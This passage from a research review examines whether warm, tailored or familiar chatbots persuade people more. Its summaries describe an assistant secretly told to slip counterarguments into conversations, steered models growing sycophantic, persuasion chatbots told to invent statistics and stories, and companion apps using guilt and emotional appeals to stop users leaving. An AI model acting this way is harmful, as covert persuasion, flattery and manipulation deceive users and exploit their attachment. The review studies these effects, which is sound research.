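The warm assistant opened with one of three fixed greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis from a list. The researchers independently varied whether the assistant tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The tailored version announced that it was tailoring its explanations and used analogies from the participant's background.

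| Tone | Tailored | Fall in confidence in the experts | Perceived warmth (out of 7) | Emotional trust (out of 7) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 11.5 points | 4.2 | 4.6 | 60% |
| Neutral | Yes | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm | No | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 58% |
| Warm | Yes | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, adding warmth alone reduced persuasion by 7.7 points, and adding tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6. The assistant with both features was more persuasive than those with only one, and did not differ significantly from the neutral, untailored assistant.

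Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations that they did not test. Praise and tailoring may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Personal references might suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a neutral one, which would explain why the combination did better. Participants did not rate how natural or manipulative the replies seemed, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

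The 7.7-point loss is probably an overestimate. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9.5 points and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. When a study has a low chance of detecting a real effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth changed persuasion by −1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 2.8. The average participant's confidence in the experts fell by 7 points, so making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would add about 3.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with that interval.

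The comparison between the two tailored assistants is more relevant to a companion chatbot that remembers its user. In that comparison, warmth increased persuasion by 4.0 points, but the interval runs from −2.6 to 10.6. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to more than triple the neutral, tailored assistant's 4.4 points.

People's decisions followed a different pattern from their confidence. In every condition, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference. Overall, 57% of initial approvers switched, compared with 9.5% of initial rejecters. The assistant therefore influenced many decisions even without emojis or personal references. But the flood risk was hypothetical, and people may defer less when the advice concerns their own money or safety.

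### What the trust ratings can and can't explain

How much participants were persuaded varied with the kind of trust they placed in the assistant. Their confidence in the experts fell by a further 3.5 points for each extra point of what Yazan and colleagues call competent trust, but by 2.9 points less for each extra point of emotional trust. Taken literally, the second result means that an emotional bond protects people from persuasion.

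That reading is doubtful. The two kinds of trust were correlated at about 0.77, so few participants had much of one without the other, and the analysis has to estimate their separate effects largely from those few. Someone who scored one point higher on both would have moved only about half a point more.

The names of the two scales are also misleading for anyone interested in relational trust. The emotional trust items measure whether people feel secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant for their decision, but none covers whether people think it cares about them. The competent trust items cover whether people think the assistant is honest, has integrity and gives unbiased information, which is at least as close to perceived goodwill as to competence. A user who thinks a companion is sincere but often wrong would be hard to place on either scale.

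Neither warmth nor tailoring changed trust significantly, and neither had a detectable indirect effect on persuasion through trust. Participants rated their trust after the assistant had made its argument, which is one reason such mediation results can be misleading.

Greetings and emojis evidently changed how the assistant came across but not how much people trusted it. Even the neutral assistants scored above the middle of the warmth scale, so the comparison was between a fairly pleasant chatbot and a more cheerful one. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies create warmth through empathy and responsiveness instead. That kind of warmth would be closer to what companion users describe.

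### A charity chatbot with eight personalities

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the UK and the EU chat for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

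The amounts people gave did not differ significantly between the eight personalities, but people who thought better of Alex gave more. Each extra point of trust was associated with another €0.97, each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92, and each extra step of closeness on the overlapping-circles measure with about €1.00.

Participants rated Alex after donating, so giving may have improved their opinion of the chatbot. People who care about wildlife may also both like a wildlife chatbot and give generously. The ratings therefore don't show that a chatbot needs to win people's trust to raise money.

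The comparison between optimistic and pessimistic versions also counts against that conclusion. Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less and thought them less competent, yet donated slightly more, a difference of borderline statistical significance. If trust caused donations at the rate the correlation suggests, the lower trust alone should have reduced donations by about €0.21 per person. Genç and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gloomy appeals may have put people in a bad mood that they relieved by giving.

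Perceived benevolence, the rating closest to relational trust, did not predict donations once the researchers accounted for trust, competence and risk. Submissive versions of Alex seemed slightly more benevolent than authoritative ones but raised no more money.

This experiment is weaker evidence about bonds than its title might suggest. None of the eight personalities was simply warm or cold, and the arguments changed along with the manner. Rational versions used statistics and emotional ones told stories, both of which the researchers instructed the model to make up. People also didn't recognise some of the personalities as intended. In a separate check, only about a quarter recognised Alex as submissive when it was also optimistic. Everyone talked to Alex before donating, so the experiment can't show how much any version raised donations above what people would have given without talking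 to it.

### An icebreaker with a fellow listener

In one experiment, a friendly chat was associated with more persuasion, but the chat was not with the persuader. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people in Japan, 120 for each of four conditions. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them to eat more regularly or healthily. In three of the conditions, a second chatbot called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu expressed doubts at first, then either agreed in the third turn or remained unconvinced.

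The icebreaker was a five-turn casual chat between the participant and Yuu before the persuader arrived. The researchers instructed Yuu to talk about itself, show empathy and ask questions. Among people who saw Yuu come to agree with the persuader, those who had chatted with Yuu first changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more on a five-point scale. They did not rate the persuader as more persuasive, so here too the ratings did not reflect the difference in attitude change.

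The result looks less impressive next to the fourth group, which had no Yuu at all. From the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report, attitude change compared with that group works out as follows:

| Condition | Attitude change compared with the persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Yuu chats first, then comes round | +0.27 |
| Yuu comes round without a chat | −0.16 |
| Yuu chats first but stays unconvinced | −0.36 |

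Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The icebreaker may therefore have offset the harm done by a sceptical stranger in the conversation, rather than making the persuader more persuasive than it would have been alone.

The chat's topic may also have contributed to its effect. Participants discussed whichever of exercise, sleep or cleaning they had rated lowest in an earlier questionnaire, and five turns about poor sleep could make people keener to improve their habits whether or not they like Yuu. Sasaki and Inaba did not measure closeness to Yuu, and they had no group in which Yuu stayed unconvinced without an icebreaker. Such a group would have helped to show whether the chat gave Yuu's opinion more weight or just made people more interested in self-improvement.

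If the effect does come from rapport, it suggests that a companion chatbot could influence people more as a peer than as an adviser. A persona that said it once doubted a savings plan but was now convinced would be doing what Yuu did. Since Yuu wasn't making the argument, participants may also have had less reason to be wary.

### One session can make people feel close to an AI

Other laboratory studies show that a single conversation can change how close people feel to a chatbot, depending on how it responds. *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn) reports two experiments in which 801 participants shared good news with a supportive or less supportive partner. How participants felt afterwards depended on the partner's style, but not on whether they believed the partner was a human or a chatbot.

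Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026, *Can humans feel connected to AI?*) varied a chatbot's style in two experiments, with 163 and 158 participants. In the first, people talked for eight minutes about anything they liked with a chatbot that was warm and empathetic, factual and unemotional, or left on its default settings (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*). Participants felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others, and about equally close to the default and factual versions.

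In the second experiment, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones. Personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more felt that the chatbot was more responsive, and those who felt this also tended to feel closer to it. But the chatbot's style mattered more than how personal the questions were. Telari and colleagues' warm chatbot replied supportively to what people had just told it, which a fixed greeting and an emoji can't do.

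Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured how much closeness increased in experiments where 492 students in Germany spent 15 minutes taking turns with a partner answering questions about themselves. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, some from real people and some from PaLM 2, an older Google model that played fictional students.

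Closeness rose by about one step on a nine-step version of the overlapping circles, even when participants correctly believed that their partner was an AI. It rose even though nothing the partner wrote responded to what the participant had said. Some of the increase may be mere familiarity, however, because no comparison group spent the same 15 minutes without an exchange.

When participants believed they were writing to a person, the AI's answers to deeply personal questions made them feel closer than real people's answers did (4.5 steps compared with 3.9). The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. This fits Moon's finding about reciprocity, although the AI's disclosures, unlike those in Moon's study, were invented. Small talk also increased closeness, by about one step, so its failure to create a bond in 2009 doesn't mean it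 never can.

Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered their final closeness from 4.2 to 3.7. A score of 3.7 is below the middle of the scale, so these students had warmed to a stranger but had not formed a close friendship.

### No bond, or a bond that doesn't persuade

A friendly manner can amplify persuasion through a bond only if it creates the bond and the bond changes how people respond to the argument. The persuasion experiments could have failed at either step. Schulman and Bickmore's small talk did not reliably increase the bond, and Yazan and colleagues made an assistant seem warmer without making people trust it more. Both results are evidence against the idea that a friendly manner persuades by itself, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if users came to care about the chatbot.

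The studies that created closeness didn't test persuasion. Kleinert and colleagues came nearest, since they planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could transfer real money to their partner. But 47% of participants transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. A harder choice, such as whether to follow the partner's advice when it contradicted their own view, might have produced more variation.

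There is a little evidence that the second step fails too, and that a good first impression does not make an argument much more persuasive. In Schulman and Bickmore's study, people who felt a stronger bond were no more persuaded. Small talk with the animated character produced the highest bond score, though the difference was not reliable, and the smallest change in attitude. In the listening experiment with human canvassers, participants came to think better of the person talking to them, but this did not detectably increase the story's effect.

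A small amplification would still be easy to miss. If a warm persona raised closeness by half a standard deviation more than a cool one, and each standard deviation of closeness added 0.2 standard deviations of attitude change, the persona's warmth would add only 0.1 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or roughly 800 with a good measure of their prior attitudes. Yazan and colleagues had about 200 people with each tone. On their scale, 0.1 standard deviations is about 2.4 points, which is within their interval for the effect of warmth.

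Even with a sample that large, the study would only measure the effect of closeness after eight or fifteen minutes. Like the people who met the canvassers, these participants had no history with their partner that would give them reason to believe it meant well. They also had nothing to lose by disagreeing with it, whereas someone who talks to the same persona every night may not want to spoil the relationship with an argument.

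## Experiments lasting days or weeks

In some experiments, people talked to the same chatbot for between five days and three months, which gave a bond more time to form. These experiments show that a warmer chatbot produces more attachment within a month. They provide less evidence about persuasion, because the one that randomised warmth has no reported results on political opinions yet, and the two that tested persuasion gave everyone an assistant with the same manner.

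### Making a model warmer or colder from the inside

The AI Security Institute divides AI's influence on people into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). Amplification, in which attachment to a chatbot makes it more persuasive, falls between the last two. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, is mainly about relationship-seeking. This behaviour includes self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment in the user.

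The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to instruct it to be warm, but users can override that instruction. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, such as telling a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend. These requests changed the relationship-seeking scores of models given written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. In a month-long experiment, some participants would therefore have received a different treatment from the one they were assigned.

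The researchers used a steering vector instead. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. To find a suitable vector, they collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The rest of the model stayed the same. During the experiment, they applied the vector at layer 31:

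steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ is the dose, and the experiment used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, Llama behaves as usual. Positive doses make it more sociable and personal, and negative doses make it more formal. In a check with 297 people, participants perceived more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and the replies stayed about as coherent. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

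Higher doses of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, slightly outside the range that participants experienced. A warmer model is therefore also more likely to give in during an argument.

### What a month of warmth did to attachment

The main experiment began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. Each talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, whether the model remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

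The table compares the average of the two warm doses with the average of the two cold ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
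| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. They are differences between a model made warmer and one made colder, so they probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

The helpfulness result may be the most useful one for studying amplification. Participants felt closer to the warm model but didn't find it noticeably more helpful (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3 points). If a warm model were more persuasive, it would therefore be harder to attribute this to a better track record. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as competence, though, so an experimenter would still want to ask whether people thought the model knew its subject.

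The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while warmth added 2.7 points. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

Attachment was highest at a dose of 0.5 and lower at 1, where the model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model behaves like Llama at a dose of about 0.3. Many people may therefore already be using assistants with a level of this behavior close to the one that produced the most attachment, without seeking out a companion app.

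Participants found the warm model 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. For 23% of participants, separation distress rose over the month while their liking for the AI fell. These participants should have become harder to persuade if persuasion depends on liking, but easier to persuade if it depends on attachment.

### How many people said goodbye

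At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, although they could have finished sooner by skipping it. Average separation distress was 66 out of 100 among those who said goodbye, compared with 36 among those who didn't.

Some of the people who said goodbye were probably just being polite, and the single-session group gives a rough idea of how many. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after a single session. A month of conversation may add another 16 percentage points. However, assignment to the month or the single session was not random, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more inclined to say goodbye anyway.

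The AI's warmth affected goodbyes only among participants who had talked to it for a month. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate level of warmth, but they were also common at the coldest level, so the warm and cold averages did not differ detectably. At the coldest level, 16% felt worse after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels. This may be because a formal reply to a farewell hurts after four weeks of daily contact.

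### The missing results on policy opinions

Half of the participants, 999 people, spent the month discussing UK policy with the AI. They chose from 25 topics, such as reform of the health service, and the researchers instructed the AI to argue for the proposal each time. The researchers had also assigned the model's warmth at random. Participants rated their support before and after every conversation, which should give nearly 19,000 measured attempts at persuasion.

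Kirk and colleagues describe these measures but leave the results on influence for a separate paper. If participants' average shifts in support over the month had a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between about 400 people with warm models and 400 with cold ones would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is small enough that an amplification of 2 points would very likely be detected.

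It would be harder to say what caused such a difference. The warm model words its arguments differently and is more inclined to agree with the user, which might make it less persuasive and hide a real effect of the bond. Comparing the first day with the fourth week could help, because the models differ in manner throughout, but differences in attachment develop only after the first day. If the warm model had no advantage on the first day but a 3-point advantage in the fourth week, its style alone would be an unlikely explanation.

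### The belief that AI is conscious

Kirk and colleagues did report a change in one general belief. At the end of the month, participants answered five questions about whether AI is actually conscious, including whether it has emotions, is aware of itself, and feels pleasure or pain. Those who had talked to a warm model scored 4.9 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one, and 11 points higher when asked how conscious AI *seems*. Most participants still thought AI is not conscious.

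Participants answered these questions only after the conversations. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but there is no earlier measurement, so we can't tell whether the warm model strengthened the belief or the cold one weakened it.

In the single-session group, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1 point at most, so an effect much above 3 points is unlikely. People may need a relationship with an AI before it changes what they believe about AI in general. Or a single session may have had an effect that faded, since this group answered a month after their conversation, whereas the others answered right after their last one.

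The 4.9 points are also not clear evidence of amplification, because the warm and cold models gave users different messages about whether AI has feelings. The steering vector made the model simulate emotion and claim to have lived through things. If a chatbot says that a user's story about her father moved it, it is telling her that AI has feelings, even if its word is worthless as evidence. A formal model gives her much less reason to think so. After a month of such remarks, people may have concluded that AI has feelings without being any more trusting of the model.

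The effects of dose fit this explanation. Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and then fell, while the belief in consciousness rose steadily with the dose. If attachment had produced the belief, the belief should also have weakened at the highest dose. With only five doses, the shapes of these curves are uncertain, but they suggest that the model's statements about itself mattered more than people's attachment to it.

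### Closeness and competence can change together

Steering produced a bond without making the model seem more helpful, but using a chatbot for longer may not have the same effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had either no information about them, information from their earlier sessions, or a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

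Repeated use affected how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than personalisation did. Everyone took part in all five sessions, so there was no comparison group to show how the answers would have changed without the conversations. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory had mostly null effects, even though participants clearly noticed it.

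If closeness and perceived competence both change with use, it is hard to tell which of them makes a long-term user easier to persuade. Personalisation did affect how receptive participants were to advice in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, but receptiveness to advice people have asked for is closer to reliance than to persuasion. Someone who wants help setting a boundary with their mother, for example, usually has no opposing opinion for the chatbot to change.

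### Three weeks of recipes and lemonade

In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) measured both trust and persuasion over three weeks. They invited people in the Netherlands to ask a text-based assistant for a recipe every weekday, and analysed the 242 who completed all the surveys. The assistant greeted them, asked what they felt like eating and wished them a delicious day. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a drink from Belvoir, a lemonade brand the researchers chose because it was not well known. Participants then rated the assistant and the brand on seven-point scales.

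| | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude towards the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Intention to buy it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

People liked the brand more as the weeks went on, but their trust in the assistant did not grow, so growing trust can't explain the average improvement. Hearing about the lemonade three times or answering questions about it might explain it. Participants also rated two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a comparison, but the analysis used only the ratings of the recommended brand.

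At any one time, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53. This could mean that some people give high ratings to everything. To account for this, Ischen and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with that person's own usual ratings. Their model estimates each person's usual level of trust and usual attitude to the brand, then tests whether a departure from one predicts a later departure from the other. If a participant usually rates her trust at 4 but gives it a 5 on day 10, the model tests whether her rating of the lemonade on day 15 is higher than usual for her.

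On average, higher-than-usual trust on day 10 predicted a higher-than-usual opinion of the brand on day 15 (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.11). The link between trust on day 5 and opinion on day 10 was not significant, and trust did not predict later intentions to buy over either interval. The number of conversations did not predict trust, but this was a weak test because nearly everyone completed almost all of them.

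The significant result is one of 12 such links in that model, and it would remain significant after a simple correction for 12 tests. The model fitted the data rather poorly by some of the usual measures. Comparing people with themselves rules out lasting differences, such as general enthusiasm, as explanations, but it doesn't rule out events during the study. Someone who cooked an excellent curry on day 9 might trust the assistant more on day 10 and then buy the lemonade it recommended.

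The trust scale also combined competence, honesty and concern for the user's interests, so a person could score highly because the recipes worked. Three weeks is a long period of use by the standards of this research, but few people would be sad to lose an assistant that suggests recipes. The results are evidence that some kind of trust may precede persuasion on a matter where few people have firm opinions, but they are not evidence about attachment.

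### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The longest of these experiments is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could give it a summary of their preferences written by the AI they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

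The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. For example, a user who disliked the idea and asked about losing work to automation might read that a basic income would help people who lost their jobs. The other two groups used the normal assistant for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had one conversation with a survey chatbot that openly argued against their view.

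Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over time.

### Why this tests exposure rather than attachment

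The two treatments differed in many ways besides familiarity, so this result can't show that a familiar assistant is less persuasive than an unfamiliar one. The survey chatbot was new to participants, but it also stuck to one subject and argued its case at length, minutes before they answered the final questions.

Familiarity did not vary between the groups either. Everyone had used the same assistant for four weeks before the persuasion began, and no group had a warmer or colder version. The randomised comparison shows how the secret instruction affected people who already knew the assistant. To measure amplification, the experiment would also have needed participants who had never used it, or who had used it without growing to like it.

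The closest thing to an estimate of amplification comes from comparing participants by how much they trusted the assistant beforehand. The hidden arguments moved trusting participants by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. The difference of 0.039 is larger than the overall effect, but it is far from significant (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.13, so trust might have made the hidden arguments several times as persuasive, or slightly less persuasive. The researchers did not randomise trust, and they measured trust in the platform, which people might have in any reliable software.

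A side experiment shows that the familiar assistant could persuade people when they discussed a topic with it. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. It presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. This effect is smaller than the survey chatbot's effect on opinions about basic income, so familiarity did not obviously make the assistant more persuasive, but the topics, instructions and comparison groups all differed.

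The hidden arguments slightly affected how participants saw the assistant. They were more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations. Their trust in it did not fall detectably. A user who is fond of a companion might overlook signs of persuasion for longer, or might be more upset after noticing them.

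### Why persuasion shrinks outside the laboratory

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the eight weeks of hidden arguments. We can roughly break this gap down using the study's other estimates.

| People and treatment | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to hidden arguments | 0.034 |
| Those who received at least one hidden argument because of the assignment | 0.068 |
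| The same estimate among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Only 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-argument group mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics halfway through to prompt more discussion of it. The instruction raised the share of people who received an argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives the effect on people who received an argument because of the instruction, which is about 0.067, roughly twice as large.

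Timing may account for another doubling. People who raised a suitable subject within a day of the final survey shifted their views further, as one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades quickly. This estimate is less reliable than the others because participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

The remaining factor of about two and a half probably reflects the strength of the message. A typical conversation with hidden arguments had 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. In the experiments on facts and message length described earlier, reducing an AI's output also made it much less persuasive.

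Most laboratory studies remove all three obstacles by paying people to discuss the chosen subject, letting the chatbot argue at length, and asking for opinions immediately afterwards. Their results show what a chatbot can do once a persuasive conversation is under way, but predicting its influence on the public also requires knowing how often such conversations happen. In this study, only 0.7% of conversations were about the midterm elections, which were weeks away.

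The obstacles for companion chatbots depend on the subject. A companion trying to change its user's opinion of basic income would have the same trouble finding an opening, and might seem odd if it kept returning to the topic. But users often talk about their own lives. Someone who talks every night about whether to leave her husband gives the chatbot a nightly chance to influence her, and she may well want a long answer. A company that wanted users to keep paying for their companion would not have to wait for a political topic to come up either. The tenfold gap is therefore a reason for caution in applying laboratory results to everyday political persuasion, but it is a poor guide to how far a companion could influence personal decisions.

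Effects on opinions may also be a poor guide to effects on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, all eight strategies designed to change behaviour changed it more than the best strategy for changing attitudes did.

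## Studies of people who already use companion apps

Some people have talked to the same companion chatbot for a year or more, which no laboratory experiment has reproduced. Researchers have surveyed these users, interviewed them and read their conversations, but have rarely recorded their opinions before and after the companion argued for something. These studies can therefore show how attached users behave and what companions say to them, but not how much more persuasive attachment makes a companion.

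### What goes with attachment to a companion

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 US adults who used Replika or Character.ai. They tested whether users who see more agency in the companion, meaning a greater ability to think, remember and plan, have a stronger parasocial experience, engage more with the companion as a result, and then become more attached.

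The answers fitted this chain. Attachment was about 0.27 standard deviations higher, through the two middle steps, for each standard deviation of perceived agency. Perceived agency predicted the parasocial experience more consistently than how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The older parasocial scale, which largely reflects liking, predicted engagement better than the newer one, which is about mutual awareness.

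Users may become attached to a companion chatbot even if it doesn't act human, if being capable and responsive is enough. That would make it harder to separate relational trust from trust in competence, because a chatbot that remembers and plans well will probably also seem competent.

Because participants answered all the questions at one time, the survey can't establish which came first. Someone may credit a companion with more of a mind because they love it. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps, about half of the chains stopped being significant, which only partly supports their original order. They also tested 840 combinations of measures, and every chain was significant except those involving the emotional tone of what users disclosed. The results are so uniform that I suspect enthusiastic users rated everything about their companions highly.

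### Old habits with a new chatbot

Hwang and colleagues then gave 110 of these users a new chatbot running on GPT-4.1. They instructed it to be an AI companion and listen, but gave it no character. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks, and it remembered their earlier sessions.

People who thought highly of their own companions also thought highly of the new chatbot. The table shows how much higher they rated their own companion than the new chatbot on seven-point scales.

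| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Parasocial interaction | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The gaps widened in the second week and then narrowed. By the fourth week the gap in attachment was no longer statistically significant, but users still found their own companion clearly harder to replace. The last row mostly measures this.

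Experienced users seem to transfer some of their bond to an unfamiliar chatbot. A persuasion study that uses such a chatbot as its "no bond" comparison would therefore understate the difference a bond makes.

Some of the narrowing of the attachment gap may come from people dropping out. Only 84 participants completed the fourth week, and less engaged participants were more likely to leave. If the 11 people lost after week 2 had rated their attachment to the new chatbot at 2.5 and everyone else had rated it at 4.5, their departure alone would raise the average by 0.23 points. The gap actually shrank by 0.55 points.

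### Who joins and who stays

Every study of current users has a self-selected sample, because people choose a companion app and can delete it whenever they like. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a theoretical paper, cites a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people with more initial trust in the chatbot, or more social attraction to it, became more dependent on it. Attached users may therefore have been unusually trusting before they opened the app.

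A companion can also seem persuasive because users who disagree with it leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion that keeps recommending a vegetarian diet, and 300 of them are already vegetarians. Nobody changes their mind, but half of the 700 meat-eaters find it preachy and quit. Vegetarians now make up 300 of the 650 remaining users, or 46% instead of 30%. If researchers compared new users with long-term ones, the companion would seem to have converted people. To tell whether it had, they would have to ask everyone about their diet on the first day and again later, including the 350 who quit.

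### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to stop users leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. They ran 200 conversations with each app, having GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges before they sent a farewell and classified the app's reply.

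Five of the apps answered with an emotional appeal 37.4% of the time on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. These rates are for new users and may differ for someone who has used a companion app for two years.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five appeals, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

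| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

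De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement than after a neutral farewell, but that baseline was very low because most people who got a neutral farewell left. The hint worked best, apparently because people were curious, and it did not make them more inclined to quit.

The appeals also made people angry, and anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time. Some people stayed just long enough to object. Among those who wrote back after Jessie grabbed their arm, about a third responded negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Across all the appeals, three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Participants rated these feelings after the extra conversation, so the conversation may have affected the ratings.

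This is influence on whether a user stays in a chat with Jessie, not on what the user believes.

It is also poor evidence about bonds, because the participants had only just met Jessie. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found no difference in the hint's effect after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Guilt explained none of the effects on these strangers, but unlike curiosity, it may depend on a relationship. "I exist solely for you" might work much better on someone who has said goodnight to the same persona for a year.

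### Grief when a persona changes

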